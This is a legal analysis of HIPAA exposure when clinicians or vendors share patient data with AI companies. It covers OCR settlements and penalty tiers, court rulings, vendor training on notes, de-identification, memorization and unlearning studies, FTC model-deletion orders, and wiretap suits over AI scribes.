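The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) is the regulator most likely to act if a hospital's patient data reaches an AI company without a business associate agreement (BAA). It has been settling HIPAA cases since 2008, and several involved conduct much like a clinician pasting records into a chatbot. At first OCR collected money only from covered entities, such as hospitals, pharmacy chains and insurers. Since 2016 it has also collected from vendors, mostly for weak security.

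OCR closes most of these cases with a resolution agreement. The organisation usually pays a sum and accepts a corrective action plan, which HHS generally monitors for three years. If the two sides can't agree, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, which the organisation can contest before an administrative law judge within HHS and then in a federal appeals court.

### Customers that had no agreement

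In each case below, a health care provider paid after letting an outside company have patient information without a BAA. Most of the providers had other failings too, so the amounts don't reflect the missing BAA alone.

| Year | Who paid | Patient data involved | What was missing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Phoenix Cardiac Surgery, Arizona | Appointments on a public internet calendar | BAAs with calendar and email companies; risk analysis | $100,000 |
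| 2016 | North Memorial Health Care, Minnesota | Database of 289,904 patients; stolen laptop with data on 9,497 | BAA with a billing contractor; risk analysis | $1.55 million |
| 2016 | Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic, North Carolina | X-ray films of 17,300 patients | BAA with a film-scanning company | $750,000 |
| 2016 | Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) | Cloud spreadsheet of 3,044 patients; stolen laptop with data on 4,022 | BAA with a cloud storage company; encryption | $2.7 million |
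| 2018 | Advanced Care Hospitalists, Florida | Billing records of up to 9,255 patients | BAA with a supposed billing company; risk analysis | $500,000 |
| 2018 | Pagosa Springs Medical Center, Colorado | Web calendar covering 557 patients | BAA with the calendar company; cancelling a former employee's login | $111,400 |
| 2024 | Providence Medical Institute, California | Records of 85,000 patients, hit by ransomware | BAA with an IT contractor; access controls | $240,000 |

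Phoenix Cardiac Surgery used an ordinary internet calendar and a public email service. HHS found that the practice had posted clinical and surgical appointments where anyone could read them. Kraus adds that it had no BAA with either provider.

The OHSU case most closely resembles a resident using a personal chatbot account. BreachExchange's *$2.7 Million HIPAA Penalty for Two Smaller Breaches* reports that it involved physicians in training from two departments. They kept a patient spreadsheet on a cloud storage service, and JD Supra says they used the service to share the file. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the university dates this from January 2011 to July 2013. OHSU found the problem and reported it to HHS itself.

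In that agreement, HHS treated a cloud service that trainees had chosen as the university's business associate, describing the company as "storing ePHI on its behalf as a business associate" (ePHI is electronic PHI). The regulations leave open whether a company works "on behalf of" a hospital when only the hospital's staff chose it. The agreement is limited evidence of how HHS would answer that question, because the cloud company was not a party, OHSU admitted nothing, and HHS did not record whether the university or the company had forbidden the use. But a hospital whose residents use chatbots should assume that OCR would start from the same position.

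The corrective action plan also resembles a plan for dealing with unapproved AI use. OHSU had to train staff on internet storage services and on which outside companies need a BAA. It had to train managers to supervise how their staff handle PHI, and it had to report staff violations to HHS within 30 days of confirming them.

A year earlier, St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Massachusetts had paid $218,400 after employees complained to OCR. Their colleagues had been storing files on at least 498 patients in an internet document-sharing application, and the hospital had not analysed the risk. Employees could report chatbot use in the same way, so a hospital may first learn of it from OCR.

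Raleigh Orthopaedic paid its vendor no cash. The vendor offered to digitize old X-ray films in exchange for the silver it could extract from them. OCR still expected a BAA, which suggests that being free would not exempt an AI service from needing one.

Advanced Care Hospitalists, a physicians' group, dealt with a man who claimed to work for a billing company. He used the company's name and website, apparently without its owner's knowledge, and patient details later appeared on that site. OCR pursued the group but announced no action against the billing company, which was less aware that it held patient records than a chatbot company would be.

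Besides OCR, state attorneys general can act against vendors under the HITECH Act. Minnesota's attorney general used that power in 2012 to sue Accretive Health, the North Memorial contractor whose employee had left the laptop in a car. Accretive settled for about $2.5 million and stopped working in the state.

### Vendors that paid themselves

At least five of the seven customer cases concern events that began before September 2013, when OCR became able to penalise vendors. OCR first settled with a business associate in 2016. The table shows some of these cases.

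| Year | Vendor that paid | Patient data involved | Main failings OCR alleged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Catholic Health Care Services, nursing home management | Stolen phone with data on 412 residents | Risk analysis; encryption | $650,000 |
| 2020 | CHSPSC, hospital management | More than 6 million people, hacked | Risk analysis; access controls | $2.3 million |
| 2023 | MedEvolve, practice software | 230,572 people, on an open server | Risk analysis; BAA with a subcontractor | $350,000 |
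| 2023 | iHealth Solutions, coding and billing | 267 people, on an unsecured server | Risk analysis | $75,000 |
| 2023 | Doctors' Management Services, practice management | 206,695 people, hit by ransomware | Risk analysis; monitoring of its systems | $100,000 |
| 2025 | Virtual Private Network Solutions, data hosting | Clients' hosted systems, hit by ransomware | Risk analysis | $90,000 |
| 2025 | BST & Co., accounting | Up to 170,000 people, hit by ransomware | Risk analysis | $175,000 |
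| 2026 | MMG Fusion, dental marketing software | About 15 million people, hacked | Risk analysis; telling its customers | $10,000 |
| 2026 | Consociate Health, benefits administration | 136,539 people, hit by ransomware | Risk analysis | $225,000 |

The Security Rule has always required a risk analysis, a written assessment of where an organisation holds electronic patient data and what could go wrong with it. Risk analysis appears so often in the table partly because OCR runs an enforcement programme devoted to it, the Risk Analysis Initiative.

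The MedEvolve case is the most useful of these for an application vendor. The company paid partly because it had no BAA with one of its subcontractors. A note-writing company would have the same problem if it sent transcripts to a model provider on ordinary commercial terms. The hosting company's case matters to cloud suppliers because OCR pursued the company for failing to analyse risks to its clients' data.

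MMG Fusion sells software that helps dental practices market themselves and contact patients. According to HHS (2026), someone broke into its systems in December 2020 and stole patients' names, contact details, birth dates and appointment times, and patient data ended up on the dark web. MMG did not tell its customers, and OCR learned of the incident from a complaint filed in January 2023. In a March 2026 settlement, MMG agreed to give the dental practices an accurate notice "to the extent possible".

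HHS said MMG is a business associate because it receives covered entities' PHI and uses its software to contact their patients. HHS did not mention any contract, which fits its view that a company's function determines whether it is a business associate. Armon and Abrams, in *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*, note that MMG admitted no wrongdoing. OCR took the company's finances into account, which explains why MMG paid one dollar for every 1,500 people affected.

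### Who gets pursued, and why the record is a poor guide

Regulators tend to punish customers for giving data to a company without a BAA, and vendors for losing data they held. OCR has announced no penalty against the internet companies in the Phoenix, OHSU and Pagosa Springs cases. No large cloud or AI company is named in the headlines of HHS's *Resolution Agreements* list, which runs from 2008 to August 2025. This may be because such companies have better security, or because OCR prefers cases it can settle easily.

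A missing BAA still matters more often than the headlines suggest. No headline after December 2018 mentions a missing BAA, yet the Providence penalty in 2024 rested partly on one, as did settlements in 2020 with the Rhode Island health system Lifespan and with Athens Orthopedic Clinic in Georgia. By then, a missing BAA was usually one of several alleged violations in a case that began with a hack or a theft.

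These cases don't bind anyone else. In the OHSU agreement, the university admits no liability and HHS does not concede that the university complied. No judge reviewed HHS's view that the cloud company was a business associate, so an AI company facing the same claim could still contest it.

These enforcement cases are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample. By October 2024 OCR had received more than 374,000 HIPAA complaints since 2003 and had collected settlements or penalties in 152 cases. It mostly learns of problems from complaints and from organisations' own breach reports. Hospitals notice stolen laptops and ransomware attacks, but a discharge summary pasted into a chatbot usually leaves no sign that they would see. The shortage of chatbot cases is therefore weak evidence that clinicians rarely do this, or that OCR doesn't object to it.

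The settlement amounts are also hard to interpret because they vary so much relative to the number of people affected. When HHS announced four ransomware settlements together in April 2026, an energy company's health plan paid about $26 for each person affected, while Consociate paid less than $2. In June, the health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts paid $450,000 over a breach affecting 10,023 people, according to HHS. That was 45 times what MMG paid over a breach affecting 15 million people.

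In October 2026, OCR announced an $800,000 settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania, after hackers had posted clinical photographs of its patients online (Fisher, 2026, *Ransomware Fallout*). The patients' lawsuit had already produced a $65 million fund. Fisher found no explanation of how OCR chose its figure or why it took so long, and doubts that outsiders will ever know. If an AI leak exposed patient data, lawsuits by patients might cost a hospital more than a settlement with OCR.

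OCR's pace of announced settlements also dropped significantly in the year and a half before August 2026, according to Fisher's *Record Access Remains an Issue* (2026). Several of the 2026 cases did not involve vendors. HHS (2026) described an August settlement with Azul Vision as its 55th over patients' access to their own records.

### How large a penalty can be

The size of an OCR penalty depends first on how blameworthy the organisation was. The four tiers of blame apply equally to covered entities and business associates. HHS set the figures below in August 2024, and its inflation adjustments should add a few per cent.

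| Tier | Per violation | Most OCR will seek per year for one provision |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $141 to $71,162 | $35,581 |
| Reasonable cause: knew or should have known, without wilful neglect | $1,424 to $71,162 | $142,355 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,232 to $71,162 | $355,808 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $71,162 to $2,134,831 | $2,134,831 |

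The regulation sets a yearly cap of $2,134,831 for every tier, but OCR announced in 2019 that it would apply lower caps to the first three because it had come to think the statute required them. Oddly, this makes the yearly cap in the lowest tier half the maximum for a single violation.

OCR can count violations by the number of patients or, when a failure continues, by the day. If a clinic used an AI note-writing tool for 200 days of one year without a BAA and OCR found reasonable cause, the minimum of $1,424 a day would come to $284,800, but the annual cap would reduce the penalty to $142,355. If the clinic had known that it needed a BAA and ignored the problem, the penalty would reach the $2,134,831 cap on the thirtieth day.

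Each cap covers only one provision. A missing BAA breaches both the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule, and a clinic without one has usually skipped its risk analysis as well, so its total penalty can exceed a single cap. OCR adjusts the total for the harm done, the organisation's record and its ability to pay.

### A stolen laptop in Texas

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center fought its penalty instead of settling. In 2012 and 2013, a thief took an unencrypted laptop and staff lost two unencrypted USB drives, which together held data on about 35,000 patients. OCR imposed a $4,348,000 penalty, and an administrative law judge upheld it in June 2018. In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the whole penalty.

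The court gave four reasons. The Security Rule requires "a mechanism" to encrypt data, and the hospital had one, even though some staff hadn't used it. The Privacy Rule's definition of disclosure implies an act that releases information to someone outside the organisation, and OCR had not shown that anyone outside had received the data. OCR had also not penalised other hospitals for similar losses, and had not explained the difference. Finally, OCR had applied the wrong yearly cap on penalties, and by the time of the appeal HHS conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000.

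A hacked AI company could use the second reason. OCR alleged that MMG had impermissibly "disclosed" the data of 15 million people, although a thief had taken it. MMG settled, so no court considered the point, and the Fifth Circuit's rulings aren't binding in Maryland, where MMG is located.

The ruling gives much less help to a hospital whose physician pastes a chart into a chatbot, because the physician deliberately sends the text and an outside company receives it. Both elements were missing in the Texas case. The hospital might do better with the argument about similar cases, since unapproved AI use is common enough that the first hospital OCR penalises could reasonably ask why it was singled out. The hospital could also point to an approved AI workspace as its "mechanism", though that would answer a charge about safeguards, not one about disclosure.

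HHS's list of enforcement actions, last reviewed in August 2025, includes the 2018 headline about the judge ruling in OCR's favour. A reader who relied on that page would wrongly think the $4.3 million penalty still stands.

### Website trackers

Many hospital websites contain small programs from advertising and analytics companies that record who visits which page. OCR published a bulletin on these trackers in December 2022, and in July 2023 it and the Federal Trade Commission warned roughly 130 hospital systems and telehealth companies about them. According to the bulletin, a tracking company that receives PHI on a hospital's behalf is a business associate and needs a BAA.

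OCR went further and treated data from some visits to public pages as PHI. If a tracker collected a visitor's IP address on a page about a particular illness or type of doctor, the combination could be PHI. Under a March 2024 revision, this depended on why the person had visited. A student researching cancer care would not create PHI, but a patient looking for a second opinion would.

The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 Judge Mark Pittman of the federal court in Fort Worth ruled in its favour in *American Hospital Association v. Becerra*. He held that an IP address plus a visit to a public web page about health does not identify a person's health condition, because neither the hospital nor the tracking vendor can know why the person visited. He vacated that part of the bulletin. HHS appealed, then dropped the appeal.

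The decision could matter for a chatbot on a hospital's public website, but it doesn't apply to a discharge summary, which contains both the patient's name and the diagnosis. The hospital could cite the ruling if the AI company received only an IP address and a record that someone had opened the chat. Its case would be much weaker if the visitor typed a question about the wound from last week's operation, because the question would supply the connection that Judge Pittman found missing.

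The rest of the bulletin survived, including OCR's position that a tracking company's promise to strip out PHI before saving anything is not enough. The hospital still needs a BAA or the patient's authorisation, because the company has already received the data. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company's promise of zero data retention. OCR suggested that if a tracking company won't sign a BAA, the hospital could hire another company that will, and have it de-identify the data before passing it to the tracking company. Intermediaries that remove patient details from AI prompts offer much the same service.

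Judge Pittman's ruling also shows that courts will strike down OCR guidance that goes beyond the statute's definitions. An AI company could challenge HHS's cloud-computing guidance in the same way, although the data at issue would plainly concern an identified patient's health.

### What OCR has done about AI

OCR does not appear to have penalised anyone for entering patient data into an AI service. None of its HHS news releases from mid-March to the end of July 2026 is about AI, and the later settlements that lawyers and reporters covered were about records access and ransomware.

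Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that OCR director Paula Stannard, speaking at the April 2026 summit, wants organisations to apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. OCR identified three main risks: data leakage, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), and exposure of PHI where there is no BAA. Stannard also announced that the Risk Analysis Initiative would expand to cover organisations that identify their risks but have no detailed plan for managing them.

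This was a conference speech, not formal guidance, but it suggests how OCR would bring an AI case. OCR would probably ask for the hospital's risk analysis, check whether it mentions AI tools, and then ask for the BAAs. Rose, a lawyer, drew a similar lesson from the MMG settlement in *HHS OCR's continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (Physicians Practice, 2026) and advises practices to include ChatGPT and AI note-writing tools in their yearly risk analysis.

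Regulators have issued little formal guidance. ADA News' *How can providers minimize discrimination in AI?* describes a January 2025 OCR letter on AI, but the letter concerns discrimination against patients, which OCR also polices. The Security Rule proposed that month mentions AI in its preamble, but Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that the final rule will not appear before July 2027. In mid-2026, after receiving more than 7,000 comments, HHS reported on its plans for AI in clinical care. HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* lists steps that include new research projects and clearer rules for medical devices, but none on BAAs or chatbots.

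It is also early, because HHS has six years from a violation to impose a penalty and often uses much of that time. OHSU reported its cloud storage problem in July 2013 and settled in July 2016. Assured Imaging, one of the four organisations in the April 2026 announcement, had reported its ransomware attack in May 2020. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so HHS could still penalise a hospital until late 2028 even for a chart that a clinician pasted in during the first month.

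## May an AI provider use patient data to improve its own models?

Most of the vendors that have paid OCR had lost patient data, but a company that signs a sound BAA and loses nothing can still break HIPAA by using the data for its own purposes. For an AI company, the most tempting use is training, because clinicians' corrections to a draft note show where the model went wrong. OpenAI trains on API data only if the customer opts in, but application vendors set their own terms. According to *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, some note-writing vendors tell clinics that their models don't learn from patient data, while others want to use recordings to improve their systems.

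### What the agreement can allow

A business associate may use PHI only as its BAA and the Privacy Rule permit, or as the law requires. The BAA generally can't authorise uses that would be unlawful for the covered entity. *45 CFR § 164.504* (2018) makes two exceptions to this limit, for the vendor's "proper management and administration" and for "data aggregation" services relating to the covered entity's health care operations.

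Some training needs neither exception. Health care operations include assessing and improving the quality of care, so a clinic may hire a vendor to tune a model on its notes, on its behalf and for its own use, if the BAA allows it. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) accepts that health care operations can cover some AI analysis of this kind, but warns that calling a project quality improvement does not make every use of PHI permissible. The legal problem arises when the vendor puts what the model has learned into a product it sells to other customers.

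Training a general model on patient data fits "management and administration" badly, though checking logs for intruders or working out a bill fits easily. If the phrase covered anything that made the vendor's product more valuable, the ban on using PHI for the vendor's own purposes would mean very little. A vendor might argue that improving its model counts because any company has to keep its product working, and the regulation does not define the line between repairing a product and improving it. Holland & Hart count product development among the vendor's own purposes and say that HIPAA, with very limited exceptions, prohibits using PHI for them without the patient's written authorisation. They warn that a vendor that misuses PHI risks fines, criminal penalties, a contract claim from the clinic and perhaps lawsuits from patients.

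Data aggregation has a narrow legal meaning, though it sounds more promising because AI companies do combine data from many customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 164.502* (2019), a business associate may pool PHI from several covered entities only for analysis that relates to those entities' own health care operations. For example, a vendor serving twenty hospitals could pool their notes to measure how often its tool invents a physical examination, and tell each hospital how its rate compares with the others'.

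If the vendor trains a model on the pooled notes, it can argue that all twenty hospitals will get better drafts. But if it then sells the model to a hospital outside the group, or to a law firm, customers that contributed no notes also benefit from them. Morgan Lewis cautions that a vendor with permission to aggregate data may not be allowed to use it for broader AI development.

### Training on de-identified notes

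De-identification is the vendor's best route. In 2008, HHS explained in *May a HIO de-identify information* that when an organisation running a health information exchange de-identifies PHI, that is itself a use of PHI, so the BAA has to authorise it. Afterwards the organisation may use the information for any purpose, subject to other laws, and HHS's answer does not exclude training a commercial model.

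A clinic may have given this permission without noticing. Morgan Lewis reports that many BAAs with AI and other health technology vendors now give the vendor the right to de-identify or aggregate data. If the clinic signs such a BAA, the vendor's right to train on the data depends on how well the vendor removes identifiers.

Removing identifiers is much harder in a clinical note than in a table, where software can delete the column of names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of hospital notes found only 39 per cent of the names in a different collection, while dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent. Even missing three names in every hundred would leave many names in millions of notes. Safe harbor makes no allowance for missed names, so a vendor that relies on software alone might do better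 with the expert method.

Removing names may not be enough to de-identify a clinical note. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that safe harbor was designed for tables of categorical data and ignores identifying clues throughout written notes. For example, neighbours would recognise a village's only midwife from a note saying she was hurt when the church roof fell in, even after software had removed her name, age and address. Safe harbor's catch-all for unique characteristics should cover those details, but software that looks for names and numbers will probably miss them.

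Vendors sometimes replace names with codes and call the result de-identified. Morgan Lewis points out that this isn't enough by itself, because anyone with the key can reverse it. The firm adds that artificial records generated from real ones are not automatically de-identified either, since the generator may reproduce details of actual patients.

### Permission from patients, or from an ethics board

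A vendor may train even on identifiable notes if patients authorise it in writing. *From Algorithm to Exam Room* calls this approach "hit-or-miss". The clinic has to explain the use to each patient and generally can't refuse to treat those who decline. Patients who decline may also differ from those who agree, so the model would learn less about them. A patient may later revoke the authorisation, but under the Privacy Rule, revocation does not undo what the company has already done in reliance on the authorisation.

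Research is another possible route, because an ethics board can sometimes waive the need for patient authorisation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) described whether AI development counts as research under HIPAA as a question "of paramount importance". The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university that publishes its findings can meet that definition much more easily than a company tuning a product for sale. The vendor would also need the clinic's agreement, since the waiver does not expand what the BAA permits.

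### When the contract ends

When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy PHI only if that is feasible. If it isn't, HHS says the BAA's protections must continue to apply to the information, and the BAA must limit further use to the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible, such as complying with another law that requires the vendor to keep the data.

The duty to return or destroy patient data works well for a folder of transcripts but not for a trained model. Training makes small adjustments to millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, and no group of weights belongs to one patient or clinic, so the vendor can't return the clinic's share. Destroying it would mean destroying a model that other customers use, so the vendor will probably say that destruction is infeasible.

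If the vendor says that destruction is infeasible, it must limit further use to the purposes that make destruction infeasible. Wanting to keep selling the model is very different from having a legal duty to keep records. On a strict reading, the vendor could store the model but could not offer it to new customers.

A vendor can avoid the problem by storing what the model learns from each clinic in a separate small file, often called an adapter, that loads on top of a shared model. The vendor deletes the file when the contract ends. This suits a model tuned for one clinic, but not a vendor that wants to use each clinic's data to improve the model for every customer.

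The duty applies to weights only if they contain PHI, and HHS's cloud guidance doesn't cover whether they do. If the vendor trained on properly de-identified notes, it has nothing to return. If it trained on identifiable notes, much depends on whether anyone can get patients' details out of the model.

### Do models repeat what they learned from patients?

Models trained on patient records can reproduce them, although the amount varies a great deal with how much of a record the person prompting already has. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tuned versions of Llama 3, an openly available model, to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They then prompted a tuned model with the opening of each record and compared its continuation with the original. About 2 per cent of the continuations copied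 at least 30 tokens in a row when the prompt was the first 50 tokens, and 28 per cent did when it was the first 500. Before tuning, the figure for the 500-token prompt was 7 per cent.

Across 10,000 replies, the tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers found these with software and checked them against the records. When they read 200 replies themselves, they found 30 details the software had missed, though 23 of those were the patient's sex, which safe harbor does not require removing. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the usual list, such as substance use and family relationships. These would matter less if nothing connected them to a particular person.

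The Yale test assumes that the attacker already has the beginning of the patient's record, which few outsiders would. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who know less. They trained an open model with about nine billion weights on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of 192 family practices. A Stanford ethics board approved the study and waived consent. The researchers then asked the model to write a note about a patient, supplying only facts such as age, sex and occupation in the weakest test and part of the patient's latest note in the strongest.

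With only the public facts, about 5 per cent of the generated text matched the patient's real notes word for word, and the model was barely better than chance at identifying sensitive diagnoses. The researchers also tested prompts with the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice location, which is roughly what an appointment reminder contains. With those details, 95.9 per cent of the generated notes included a passage copied from the patient's records, and on average those notes drew on nearly three separate visits.

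The model also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To check that it wasn't inferring these from age and sex, the researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes they had left out of training. The scores for those patients were 0.29 and 0.32 lower, so most or all of the model's advantage over guessing came from training on the patient's notes.

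This is close to a worst case. The researchers trained the model only on notes from patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, used each note three times, and skipped the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. More than a third of the copied text was standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain". The researchers present the results as evidence that such leakage can happen and do not estimate how often it would.

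De-identified training data seems to leak less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on de-identified hospital records made up of medical codes instead of text. The model never confidently predicted a sensitive diagnosis from a patient's basic demographics alone. It did so more often when given the first 50 codes in the record, but such a prediction isn't always a leak. In one case the model suggested HIV after seeing a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a competent doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its attempts for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little more than falls, which looks more like memorization.

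A Munich experiment is closer to what a note-writing vendor would do. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German discharge reports to write follow-up plans. The reports included patients' names, which the task did not require. The researchers then gave the models the text just before a name, plus its first letter, and asked them to complete it. In one run, the smallest Llama model produced 91 correct names after training and 25 before, but both totals covered only 15 different names. Many of the correct answers may have been guesses at common names, so this is weak evidence of a leak.

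The same researchers tried four ways of reducing leakage. One, differential privacy, adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. Another trains the model to prefer text in which names are masked. In a larger Llama model, this cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3 and slightly lowered the quality of the follow-up plans. No method eliminated leakage in every model.

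### Taking a patient out again

Retraining a model without the patient's notes is the only sure way to remove them, but it is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data.

In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on 8,820 published, de-identified patient notes and on questions about them. They then used four unlearning methods to make it forget between 5 and 25 per cent of the patients. Two methods left the model useful but barely made it forget anything. A third made it forget, but reduced its answers to repeated words. The fourth handled smaller shares of patients but broke down at 20 per cent. Even when a model stopped answering the questions it was trained on, it could often answer new ones about the same patients.

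Making a model forget some patients can also make it less accurate about others. With the two gentler methods, the model scored about 0.83 out of 1 on questions about the remaining cancer patients after the researchers removed 441 cancer patients, and about 0.37 after they removed 2,205. Davoudi and colleagues warn that using these methods to honour a deletion request would create "a false sense of privacy compliance".

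Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, reached a similar result with models that predict ten common diagnoses from hospital records. They tested four methods on requests to forget as few as 64 records, and better forgetting generally came with worse predictions.

There are better results for making a model forget a whole category of data. *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026) reports near-complete forgetting on hospital data after changing just 0.19 per cent of a model's weights. But a patient wants one record removed and everything else left intact. The method also leaves the deeper layers of the network unchanged, so the model may still hold information that it no longer uses in its answers.

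*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) describes a method for removing identifiers, rather than all of a patient's data, from a trained model. If it worked well enough, a vendor might claim to have de-identified the model after training. That could reduce the risk to patients, but it would not excuse the training if the BAA had not allowed it.

### Orders to delete the model

Regulators have sometimes made a company delete the whole model. The example closest to health care is the FTC's proposed settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Rite Aid would have to delete its customers' photos and videos and any "models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

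The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had taken data from Facebook users. In January 2021 it applied the remedy to Everalbum, which had used people's photos to improve its facial recognition. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that one commissioner called the Everalbum order an "important course correction" because the agency had previously let violators keep algorithms built on data they should not have had. CyberScoop counted five such cases by the time of the FTC's settlements with Amazon, one of which covered algorithms derived from its Ring cameras' videos.

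None of these cases involved hospital notes, but the FTC could apply the same reasoning to them. If a vendor promised clinics that it would not train on their notes and then did, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, as it did with GMR's claims about security. An order to delete the model also avoids the technical problem of finding one patient's data in the weights.

Deleting a model also takes it away from every other clinic that uses it. Mintz quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as saying that the FTC's authority to order deletion comes from its power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. Deleting a small model that a vendor tuned on one hospital's notes would probably meet that standard, but it would be much harder to justify deleting a huge general model because its training data included a few thousand notes.

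The FTC may also be growing less keen on deletion remedies. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said such deletions are viewed as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other enforcers and private litigants have meanwhile begun to ask for the remedy, sometimes in cases that go beyond unlawfully collected data.

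### Better tools, but for whom?

Vendors have a serious argument for learning from patient data. In the Yale study, tuning raised the share of patients whose first diagnosis from the Llama model was correct from 48.6 to 54.8 per cent. The gains were larger in some specialties, at 11 percentage points in cardiology and nearly 13 in nephrology. If a note-writing vendor can't learn from its customers' corrections, its software may keep adding the same invented heart examination to notes for years, and patients will bear some of the harm.

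However, the Yale researchers trained and tested their models on patients from the same health system. A hospital can get that benefit from a model tuned for its own use, which HIPAA already allows it to commission. The study is weaker support for training a product for everyone on identifiable notes. It also suggests limiting how long a model is trained. In one of the models, accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data, and by the tenth it had fallen while the rate of copying had risen from 7.5 to 11.6 per cent.

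The objection to this use is that a company is a business associate because it works on the clinic's behalf, and a company that trains its own product on the clinic's notes is working for itself. A vendor is unlikely to escape HIPAA by arguing that it therefore isn't a business associate when it trains its models. It received the notes to do the clinic's work, and HHS can penalise a business associate directly for using PHI in ways its agreement doesn't allow. Even if the argument succeeded, the clinic would have given patient records to an outside company for that company's own purposes, which normally requires the patients' authorisation. Courts hearing wiretap suits also ask whether a company could use what it recorded for its own purposes.

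HIPAA allows a clinic to let a vendor train on its notes in return for a lower price if the notes are properly de-identified and the BAA permits it. If the notes are identifiable, the discount could make the arrangement a sale of PHI, because payment does not have to be in cash. The Privacy Rule forbids such a sale without the patients' authorisation.

A clinic that doesn't want a vendor to use its notes to improve models should say so in the BAA, because it can't tell from the drafts it receives whether the vendor has trained on its notes. Morgan Lewis suggest restricting the use of PHI to train or improve models without appropriate authorisation, and adding audit rights so that the clinic can check.

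## Which other legal categories could an AI provider fall into?

HIPAA classifies a company mainly by whom it works for. Other laws depend on different facts, such as whether the patient agreed to a recording or who now holds the record, so a business associate can also belong to another category. For example, a note-writing vendor with a sound BAA can face a wiretap suit, and a chatbot company that HIPAA doesn't cover can still have legal duties in Texas.

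### An eavesdropper on the visit

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one participant consents, so the clinician's agreement is usually enough. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter. Section 631 covers outsiders who intercept messages in transit, and section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation unless every participant consents. A person can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

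Patients have brought several suits over Abridge, a tool that records visits and drafts the notes. In one, a patient accuses Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, of secretly recording visits from April 2025 and documenting consent that patients had not given (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). The patient learned of the recording by reading the notes of a July appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. A template that adds the same consent sentence to every note can create a false record unintentionally. A clinic would do better to have the clinician enter the patient's answer.

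In April 2026 three patients sued two more California health systems, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) lists claims under CIPA, the federal Wiretap Act, California's medical confidentiality and unfair competition laws, and the common law of privacy. Alston & Bird warn that damages could grow quickly if courts count each visit separately. At $5,000 a visit, a thousand unlawfully recorded visits would come to $5 million. The firm also warns that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence.

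The suits have spread beyond California. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one under Pennsylvania's wiretap law, which, like California's, generally requires everyone's consent. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes an Ohio suit in which a parent alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio generally requires only one participant's consent to a recording, so the training allegation probably matters more there. Since 1999, Ohio courts have also let patients sue a hospital that discloses their medical information to an outsider without permission.

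### Is the vendor the clinic's recorder or a stranger?

Much of the argument under section 631 concerns whether the vendor counts as an outsider. A clinic can't eavesdrop on its own phone calls, and vendors say their software is merely the clinic's recorder. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, describes two tests that courts have used. Under the extension test, a vendor is an outsider only if it uses the recording for its own purposes. Under the capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, the vendor only has to be able to do so.

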